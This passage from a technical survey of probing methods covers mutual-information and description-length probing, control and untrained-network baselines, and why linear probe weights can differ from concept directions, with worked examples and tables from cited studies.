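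Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. We can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average loss on unlimited data is never lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so each probe gives a lower bound on the information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and features that encode the answer.

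Pimentel and colleagues then point out an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence $S$ can add information about its labels:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

If the encoder gives every sentence different features, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the features carry as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved something close to it for decoder-only models. A perfect probe would then get the same score from a pretrained encoder, the raw text or any untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The score would measure how far a sentence determines its tags, which is a property of language.

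Their measurements did not reach this ideal. In eleven languages, they compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each case they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In six of the languages, BERT was slightly worse than fastText. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

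BERT's features cannot hold less information than the word alone, since they determine the word. The negative results arise because the probes had limited data and some features were harder to learn from. Even the search for the best probe therefore measured ease of extraction as well as information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously.

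Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information was never what researchers wanted to know. Their example, an encrypted document that holds as much information as the plain text, makes the same point as Alain and Bengio's photograph printed as code. They prefer a measure of usable information, called V-information, which counts only what probes from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. The remaining uncertainty becomes

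$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. Choosing linear probes is then a hypothesis about the form in which the encoder holds the concept, and a high score supports the hypothesis.

The two sides also disagree about memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues object that learning a language includes memorising words, so a probe should not lose credit for doing it. They add that a simple lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. Their baseline is instead a control function, which strips information from the features, for example by keeping only the word's identity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later compared the two approaches, and Belinkov reports that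 they are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

Researchers disagree about whether one type of error counts against larger probes. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often labelled "Systems" in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. They suggest that the probe had combined two signals, a plural ending and a proper name, into a distinction that the encoder did not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that larger probes make fewer errors overall, so a smaller probe is more likely to mislead.

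The argument about information is sound, but it gives little reason to train large probes. If we already know that the features hold as much information as the sentence, we don't need a probe to estimate how much they hold. A large probe is useful for building the best possible detector, but a restricted probe is a better test of what the encoder has computed, because that question is about the form of the information.

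### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. The sender and receiver agree on a probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both train the probe on it. They then use the probe's predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so labels it predicts correctly with high confidence take almost no bits.

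With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length of this online code is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{n=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_n \mid h_n)}$$

where $q_j(y_n \mid h_n)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $n$ after training on the first $t_j$ examples. As an example, take 800 two-valued labels and two encoders, A and B. For simplicity, suppose that the probe gives the same probability to the correct label throughout each block.

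| Labels | Probability with A | Bits with A | Probability with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uncompressed) | 100.0 | none (uncompressed) | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 14.8 | 0.80 | 64.4 |
| 401–800 | 0.98 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 11.7 |
| Total | | 141.7 | | 249.8 |

The probes end up equally good, so their final scores would not distinguish the encoders. The code for B is still 76% longer, because the probe needed more examples to learn from B's features.

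Voita and Titov also split the total into bits for the data and bits for the probe. If the receiver already had the final probe, sending all 800 labels would take about 23 bits. The remaining 118 bits for A and 226 for B are the implied description length of the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that this remainder is an upper bound on a particular measure of the trained parameters' description length.

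On ELMo, description length distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. A probe with two hidden layers, given only the word vectors, was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

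They also tried a second code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. It therefore found a small probe automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had searched for one by hand.

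Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). But they must still choose a probe family, and the method does not protect against correlates of the concept, because a strong correlate helps a probe learn quickly and so shortens the code.

### What the features add to a baseline

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that the first layer helps the probe with tagging because word identity is easier to read from it. If so, the probe's higher accuracy on the first layer is weak evidence that this layer represents grammar better.

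The usual way to control for word identity is to subtract the accuracy of a probe on the word vectors alone. This can be badly misleading when the features and the baseline contain different information about the tag. Suppose 90% of words have only one possible part-of-speech tag and the rest are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. Word identity alone then gives 95% accuracy. Suppose also that the features record only the tags of the ambiguous words. A probe on these features gets the ambiguous 10% right and might guess 30% of the rest correctly, for a total of 37%. Subtraction gives −58 points, even though the features supply exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

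Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the probe both. With $B$ for the baseline and $h$ for the features, the score is

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zero vector keeps the input the same size. In the example, the probe with both inputs gets every word right, so the features add 5 points.

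For a set of 17 parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction had given 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 bits and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a later language model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information had appeared to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that most of the information that faded was already available from the word vectors, while the information that depends on context lasted much longer. Conditioning did not change the results for names of people and places or for sentiment.

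The baseline can also be a suspected correlate, such as the background in the earlier example of a noisy shape output. The background matched the shape in 90% of images, and residualisation cut the probe's accuracy from 97.7% to 69%. Conditional probing gives a more accurate picture of what the encoder contributes. The background alone gives 90% accuracy, and adding the features raises this to 98.8%, a gain of 8.8 points. But if shape and background always coincide, the gain is zero for any encoder, and only new data can help.

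### Untrained networks

A control task uses random labels, which an encoder cannot have learned, so it is supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running part-of-speech tagging with real and with random labels on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The paper used two ordinary probes and a trained prompt of 200 vectors, which is placed before the text and steers the model itself to output a tag. The table gives accuracies in percent.

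| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The neural-network probe had the same capacity in both cases, but its accuracy on the random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, so the difference must come from the features. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the features.

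The two checks also rank the methods differently. By selectivity, the trained prompt is the worst of the three, with a difference of 19.8 points. By the untrained-network check it is the best, because it scored lowest there, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues interpret this low score as a sign that the prompt learns little of the task by itself. They also suggest that noise in an untrained network may prevent a prompt from learning, in which case the low score is weaker evidence in the prompt's favor.

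Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags works out at 71.2% for ELMo's first layer, 65.2% for the second, and 75.7% for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare probes on the same features, but between layers or encoders it mixes the probe's ability to memorise with how easily words can be identified from the features.

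Control accuracy rose in the untrained version of ELMo but fell in the untrained GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers, whereas Li and colleagues reset every weight. Researchers who use a random-initialisation baseline therefore need to state which weights are random. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes another version, which trains the word vectors on the probing task and leaves the later layers random. This baseline is harder to beat because it can learn something about each word that helps with that task.

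### Geometry in eight language models

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) show what these baselines can reveal. They gave eight language models engineering sketches written as lists of lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates. They trained linear probes to predict the relation between two elements (one of eight, such as parallel, tangent or none), which is a local property. Other probes predicted a global property, whether the whole sketch has too few constraints, too many, or the right number.

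For each model, they also probed a copy with random weights. To see how well the classes can be predicted from the input alone, they trained classifiers directly on the coordinates and other numbers in the sketch. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally.

| Classifier and input | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear, raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
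| Boosted decision trees, raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear, untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear, pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Probes on the pretrained models scored 0.174 to 0.220 higher than probes on untrained copies for the local relation, but only 0.041 to 0.051 higher for the global status. Most of the global score was available without training the model. This is possible because layers of random weights mix the inputs nonlinearly, and wide enough layers can make almost any smooth function of the input linearly decodable. If guessing were the only baseline, the pretrained models would appear to represent both properties well.

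The boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, reached about 0.70 on the local relation from the raw numbers. This shows that the input already contained the answer, which the untrained models could not show. Pretraining made the answer accessible to a linear probe and easier to learn from few examples. With 400 training pairs, linear probes on three of the pretrained models scored 0.611 to 0.627, while the trees reached at most 0.484.

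Part of the local gain came from the order in which the sketch lists its elements. When Liang and colleagues shuffled the order, the pretrained score fell by 0.107 to 0.129, but it was still 0.059 to 0.100 higher than the untrained models' scores with the original order.

They also report selectivity of 0.558 to 0.597 for the local relation, but this is less informative because they shuffled the labels among individual examples, which leaves no rule that a probe could memorise and apply to new sketches. The control score works out at about 0.12, the same as guessing, so selectivity here is just the probe's score minus chance.

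The smaller gains call for some caution because each model had only one untrained copy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, found that the scores of two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. In the geometry study, however, the gain on the global property was positive for all eight models, and their untrained copies scored within 0.014 of one another, so a small real gain is more likely than an accident of the random weights. The evidence that pretraining helped was weaker in the EEG study, where the untrained copy did at least as well as the pretrained model for three of six models on sleep staging and three of six on emotion.

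Liang and colleagues then tested whether prompting the models would recover the relations that the probes had found. They had each model complete a line naming the relation between two elements and took the most likely of the eight possible answers as its response. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, while the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on the same pairs. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for certain words raised their scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

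After light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models improved from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. They may already have had the information and only needed training to express it, but fine-tuning can also change the features. Pushing the features from "no relation" towards "parallel" produced the intended answer at most 7% of the time, and did no better overall than pushing them in random directions. A high probe score, even one well above an untrained network's, was therefore a poor guide to what these models would answer.

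### Testing against many random networks

A single untrained copy gives no idea of how much the baseline varies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test based on many copies. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to emotional photographs in a dead fish. In the proposed test, the researcher trains one probe on the real model and one on each of $B$ randomised copies, then computes

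$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real model}}{B + 1}$$

A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 20 copies, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to BERT, comparing it with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for part of speech passed only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. Probes on the word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Adding random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

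The sentiment result shows that the comparison with guessing gave almost no evidence about training. It does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because the probes are imprecise with so few sentences and the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

The paper also suggests other random comparisons, such as resetting a single block of the network, using checkpoints from early in training, and rotating the features at random. Rotation cannot work as a baseline for the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because logistic or ridge regression with the usual penalty adjusts its weights to the rotation and makes the same predictions. The real model can therefore never score higher than its rotated copies.

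### Which baseline answers which doubt

| Doubt about a high score | Comparison to make | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised a label for each word or position | Control task with a random label for each word or position | Whether the probe did memorise, and whether it used a correlate |
| The answer is easy to compute from the input | Linear and flexible classifiers on the raw input | Whether the encoder makes the answer easier to extract |
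| The word vectors already hold the answer | Conditional probing with the word vectors as baseline | Whether training or architecture produced the gain |
| The architecture accounts for the score | The same probe on several untrained copies | Which part of the training mattered |
| The probe needed a great deal of data or capacity | Description length, or accuracy with fewer examples | Whether what it learned so easily is the concept |
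| A known correlate accounts for the score | Conditional probing with the correlate as baseline | Correlates nobody thought of, and cases of complete overlap |

It is sensible to start with the raw-input classifier because it needs no encoder. If a linear classifier on the raw input already matches the probe, the other comparisons add little. If only a flexible one does, as in the geometry study, the researcher still needs to test whether training the encoder made the answer easier to extract, using untrained copies of the encoder and small training sets for the probes. The researcher should tune each baseline as carefully as the main probe, because a badly tuned baseline makes the encoder's contribution look larger than it is.

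## Reading the probe's weights as a concept direction

A probe's weights form a vector with one entry per feature. Many researchers treat this vector as the direction in which the encoder represents the concept, and measure angles between such vectors to learn how concepts are related. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, found a cosine of 0.62 between the weights of ordinary object probes and those of probes trained without the object.

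*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares moral concepts by the angles between their probes' weight vectors. The concepts are six categories of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, namely care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson then used the cosine between two weight vectors as a measure of how closely the model relates the two categories. An average near 1 would suggest that the model only detects moral content in general, and an average near 0 that it treats the categories as unrelated.

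The moral probes' average similarity was 0.26 over the ten layers with the most stable estimates. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, the average was 0.013. The moral probes' average rose from 0.06 before the model was trained to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, so the similarity came from training. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the model represents the categories as distinct but connected by a shared moral component.

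This conclusion assumes, often wrongly, that a probe's weights point along the concept direction, which is the direction in which the features move when only the concept changes.

### Weights that cancel a nuisance

Take an encoder with two outputs,

$$h = (c + n,\; n)$$

where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is a nuisance, uncorrelated with it and with the same variance of 1. Changing $c$ affects only the first output, so the concept direction is $(1, 0)$. But the first output alone gives a noisy reading of $c$. The best linear probe subtracts the second output from the first, which leaves exactly $c$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Both outputs get equally large weights, although the second holds no information about $c$ by itself. The cosine between the weights and the concept direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

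Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to find the tissue behind some function could cut in the wrong place. They call the weights a filter, because the weights specify how to combine the outputs to extract the concept, and the concept direction a pattern, because it specifies how strongly the concept appears in each output.

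The two can differ by much more than 45 degrees. If the second output is $0.1n$ instead of $n$, the perfect probe has weights $(1, -10)$, and the cosine falls to 0.10. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a concept's direction and its probe can be almost perpendicular, but not if both vectors have lengths close to 1. The two-output encoder shows why. A probe that recovers $c$ exactly must have $w^\top a = 1$, where $a$ is the concept direction, so

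$$\cos(w, a) = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

A long weight vector is therefore a sign that the probe is cancelling something. Rescaling all weight vectors to length 1 before comparing them removes this sign.

The angle between two probes can mislead even more, because it can make two concepts look opposed when their feature directions overlap. In the encoder $(c+n,\, n)$, the perfect probe for $n$ has weights $(0, 1)$, and its cosine with the probe for $c$ is $-0.71$. But $c$ and $n$ move the features in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose cosine is $+0.71$.

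Probes for unrelated concepts can also have similar weights. Suppose the outputs are $(c_1 + n,\; c_2 + n,\; n)$, where the concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the nuisance $n$ are all independent. The probes for the two concepts have weights $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. The concept directions are at right angles, but the probes have a cosine similarity of 0.5, only because both subtract the third output to cancel $n$.

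### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts filters into patterns. Let the columns of $W$ be the weights of one or more probes, $\Sigma_h$ the covariance matrix of the features, and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs. The patterns are the columns of

$$A = \Sigma_h W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

With a single probe, this is just the covariance of each feature with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the two-output encoder,

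$$\Sigma_h w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output has variance 1, so the conversion recovers the concept direction exactly.

A simpler method is to take the average features of the examples with the concept and subtract the average of those without it. The nuisance has the same average in both groups, so the difference again points along $(1, 0)$. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues call this vector the Pattern-CAV, where CAV stands for concept activation vector, a common name for a concept direction in image research. They derive it by predicting each feature from the label, the reverse of what a probe does.

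Converting the weights of a least-squares probe gives the same direction as the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that this also holds for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. For logistic regression, the two directions are close in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the converted weights of 150 probes had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means. The unconverted weights had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The conversion is therefore most useful to someone who has a trained probe and the features but no longer has the labels.

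A probe's weights can also point in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between the two for compassion in two language models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

The penalty on large weights affects the angle. In the two-output encoder, a ridge probe with penalty $\lambda$ and $N$ training examples has weights proportional to $(1 + \lambda/N,\; -1)$. Their cosine with the concept direction is 0.71 without a penalty, 0.89 at $\lambda = N$, and 0.995 at $\lambda = 9N$. Researchers usually choose the penalty for accuracy, so the angle they report depends partly on a setting they chose for another reason.

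Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on image classifiers. They found the true concept direction by adding a concept to an image, such as a printed timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and measuring how the features changed. In VGG16, an older classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The linear classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

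They then retrained the classifier to respond less to changes along the estimated timestamp direction. Before retraining, 62% of the evidence for VGG16's predictions came from the timestamp, according to a method that traces predictions back to pixels. Retraining with the difference of means reduced this to 26%, while retraining with four kinds of classifier weights reduced it only to 54–60%. On two other networks, no vector lowered the share by more than three points, but the difference of means still gave the best accuracy on images with the timestamp. For ResNet-18, it raised this accuracy from 54% to 73%, while the classifier weights reached at most 60%. However, it also lowered accuracy on images without the timestamp from 84% to 76%. For EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means raised accuracy on images with the timestamp from 55% to 61%, while the classifier weights left it at 55%.

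Using the wrong vector can also make a test show an effect that doesn't exist. A popular test called TCAV takes the dot product of a concept vector and the gradient of the model's output, which measures how the output changes when the features change. Suppose the next layer of the two-output encoder uses only the second output, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing $c$ then has no effect on the model, and the concept direction correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The probe's weights give $-1$, so a researcher using them would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the model's output.

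### When the nuisance correlates with the concept

The difference of means works in these examples because the nuisance averages out. If $c$ and $n$ have a correlation of 0.8, the nuisance no longer averages out, and the difference of means points along $(1.8,\, 0.8)$. The probe's weights stay at $(1, -1)$ because subtracting the second output from the first still leaves exactly $c$. The table gives the cosine of each vector with the concept direction, using a least-squares probe without a penalty. It also includes an encoder that represents the concept and the nuisance in separate outputs.

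| Features | Correlation of $c$ and $n$ | Probe weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(c + n,\; n)$ | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $(c + n,\; n)$ | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| $(c,\; 3n)$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(c,\; 3n)$ | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Correlation between the concept and the nuisance in the data distorts the difference of means, while overlap between their directions distorts the probe's weights. Researchers can often control the correlation through their choice of data, but the encoder determines the overlap. This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means when the data are balanced. When they aren't, the difference of means can be mostly nuisance, as in the last row.

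Converting a single probe's weights doesn't solve this problem, because the result is again $(1.8,\, 0.8)$. If the researcher has labels for the nuisance and trains a probe for it too, the full formula returns $(1, 0)$, because $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$ corrects for the correlation between the two probes' outputs. Minimal pairs also work, because the nuisance is the same in both members of a pair and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

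The weights are better for detecting a concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a mass-mean probe, which takes the difference of means as the direction of truth in a language model. To classify new statements from the same distribution, they first multiply this direction by the inverse covariance matrix, which cancels interference much as a trained probe does. They report about the same accuracy as logistic regression. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise distinguishes the direction in which a concept moves the features from the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes.

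The difference of means is also more stable than the probe's weights. The study of chain-of-thought features trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means.

With few examples and many features, the data may not determine the probe's weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression classified all the training images correctly for each of their 148 objects. Without a penalty on large weights, such a probe can always improve its fit by making its weights larger, so there is no best solution. The final direction then depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whereas Adam, another common algorithm, produced noticeably different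 weights.

### The moral directions reconsidered

The moral probes are in this situation, with 64 training sentences each, 2,048 features and Adam as the training algorithm. Reblitz-Richardson checked the result by computing differences of means, which had cosines between 0.67 and 0.72 with the probe weights. At the first layer, the average cosine between moral categories was 0.41 for the differences of means and 0.22 for the probe weights.

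The positive relation between the categories therefore doesn't depend on using probe weights, and it may be stronger than the main result suggests. Random error also lowers the cosine between two estimated directions. For example, if each estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors are independent, a true cosine of 0.4 appears as about 0.26.

It is less clear what the categories share. The six control concepts have little to do with one another, while all six moral categories contrast moral sentences with neutral ones. Six kinds of sport, each contrasted with neutral sentences, might also give a positive average cosine. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional intensity rather than morality. The choice of neutral sentences also matters, since the average cosine of the non-moral probes rose to 0.53 when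 they all used the same ones.

A comparison with a second dataset casts more doubt on the directions. Reblitz-Richardson computed them again for the larger OLMo-2 7B from published descriptions of moral violations, five per category. The cosine between the two datasets' directions for the same category was 0.07 to 0.21. Within the new dataset, the directions for different categories had average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer, so they were more similar to each other than to the other dataset's directions for the same categories. The small samples and a shared set of neutral sentences explain some of this gap, but much of each direction probably reflects the particular texts used to compute it.

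### The angle between a concept and a shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, uses the angle between weight vectors as a warning sign. The measure is the absolute cosine between a probe for the task and a probe for a shortcut:

$$\text{CDRE} = |\cos(w_{\text{concept}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})|$$

The letters stand for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with shortcuts and trained the probes at intervals during fine-tuning. In one experiment, 99% of the training reviews used capital letters if negative and lower case if positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% when they were trained without the shortcut.

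Singh then added a penalty that pushes the concept and shortcut directions apart during fine-tuning. In a larger run with the capital-letter shortcut, the penalty lowered the cosine between them from 0.28 to 0.07 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 for Gemma. Accuracy without the shortcut rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. The penalty also helped when the shortcut was the number of words two sentences share. It made almost no difference when the shortcut was a speaker label in front of each review, where the cosine was below 0.01 after fine-tuning even without the penalty. Singh concluded that the measure can identify the shortcuts worth correcting.

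The evidence for this is weak. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the penalty helped, which is surprising across two models and two tasks. Most results come from a single random seed, and the probes for the review task used only 100 examples.

The measure also doesn't track the harm consistently. In the first set of runs, Llama was 30 points less accurate without the speaker-label shortcut than with it. The gap for word overlap was only 15 points, although Singh treats the speaker label as the relatively harmless case. A low cosine doesn't rule out harm, because a model can represent the concept and the shortcut in separate outputs and still add them together in a later layer. A high cosine can come from a nuisance that both probes cancel, as in the example with a cosine of 0.5.

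### More concepts than dimensions

The encoders in these examples have enough outputs to represent every variable separately. Real encoders may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This is possible if only a few concepts are active in any one input. In superposition, the concept directions have to overlap, so a probe can fail even when its weights match the concept direction exactly.

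Suppose an encoder represents three concepts in two outputs:

$$h = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

Each $z$ is 0 when its concept is absent and between 0 and 1 when it is present, and at most two concepts are present at once. The representation is linear, and the direction of the first concept is $(1, 0)$. In the training data, the first and third concepts each appear only with the second, so $z_1$ and $z_3$ are never both active. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ can therefore perfectly classify whether $z_1$ is above 0.5.

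The probe makes mistakes on inputs that combine the first and third concepts. If both have the value 1, the first output is 0 and the probe classifies the first concept as absent. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right 62.5% of the time. No linear probe can be right for every combination, because the boundary it would need is bent. The features still contain the information, since a method that looks for at most two positive concept values that reproduce the features will find the correct ones.

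Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe this as the difference between representing a concept linearly and making it linearly accessible. They use a bound from Garg and colleagues to estimate how many dimensions an encoder needs to store a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. Recovering the concepts takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear ones, compared with the 4,096 in a typical language model. The estimates leave out constant factors, so they only indicate orders of magnitude.

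Their main experiments use artificial features, so the correct answer is known. They mix the concepts at random into fewer dimensions, for example 100 concepts into 47, with ten active at a time. When the first concept is active, the other active concepts all come from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The task is to predict whether the first concept's value is above 0.5, and guessing is right half the time.

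Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active concepts that explains each feature vector. Sparse coding needs a dictionary, a list of the concept directions. With the correct dictionary, its accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. In the experiment that varied the number of concepts, sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the features reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In an experiment with 100 concepts that varied the amount of training data, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 88% and the linear probe 68%.

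The linear probe struggles partly because the first concept is correlated with half of the others in the training data. An unpenalised linear probe could still isolate the first concept if the features had at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. Under superposition they have fewer, so it can't.

The dictionary used in sparse coding is difficult to learn. Beyond about 500 to 1,000 concepts, the learned dictionaries became worse and the linear probe was more accurate than sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative that trains a network to find the active concepts in one step, had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

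On real language models, the differences were small. In the corrected results for Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over eight text-classification datasets was 95.79% for sparse coding, 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for a sparse autoencoder. Sparse coding beat the linear probe on six of the eight. On the smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding averaged 92.38% and the linear probe 92.21%. But these tests used the same kinds of text for training and testing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural text, so they could not test whether linear probes on language models fail in the same way.

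## Measuring whether concepts combine additively

A concept has a single direction in an encoder only if changing the concept always moves the features in the same way. But the features could move one way when a red square becomes a red heart and another way when a blue square becomes a blue heart. A linear probe for shape might still classify all four images correctly, so its accuracy doesn't show whether shape has a single direction.

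Linear factorization rules this out. It means that each feature vector is a sum of one vector per concept value:

$$h_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ lists the value of each concept in the image, and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the vector for the value of concept $i$. The definition comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), a study of models that link images and text. With two concepts of two values each, it requires the four feature vectors to form a parallelogram:

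$$h_{\text{red heart}} - h_{\text{red square}} = h_{\text{blue heart}} - h_{\text{blue square}}$$

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* that word vectors sometimes have the same pattern, with the step from "man" to "king" matching the step from "woman" to "queen".

Additive features are a compact code. One version of dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, varies colour, shape, size, orientation and two position coordinates, which gives 180,000 combinations. If the features are additive, 49 vectors are enough to represent every combination.

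### New combinations of familiar concepts

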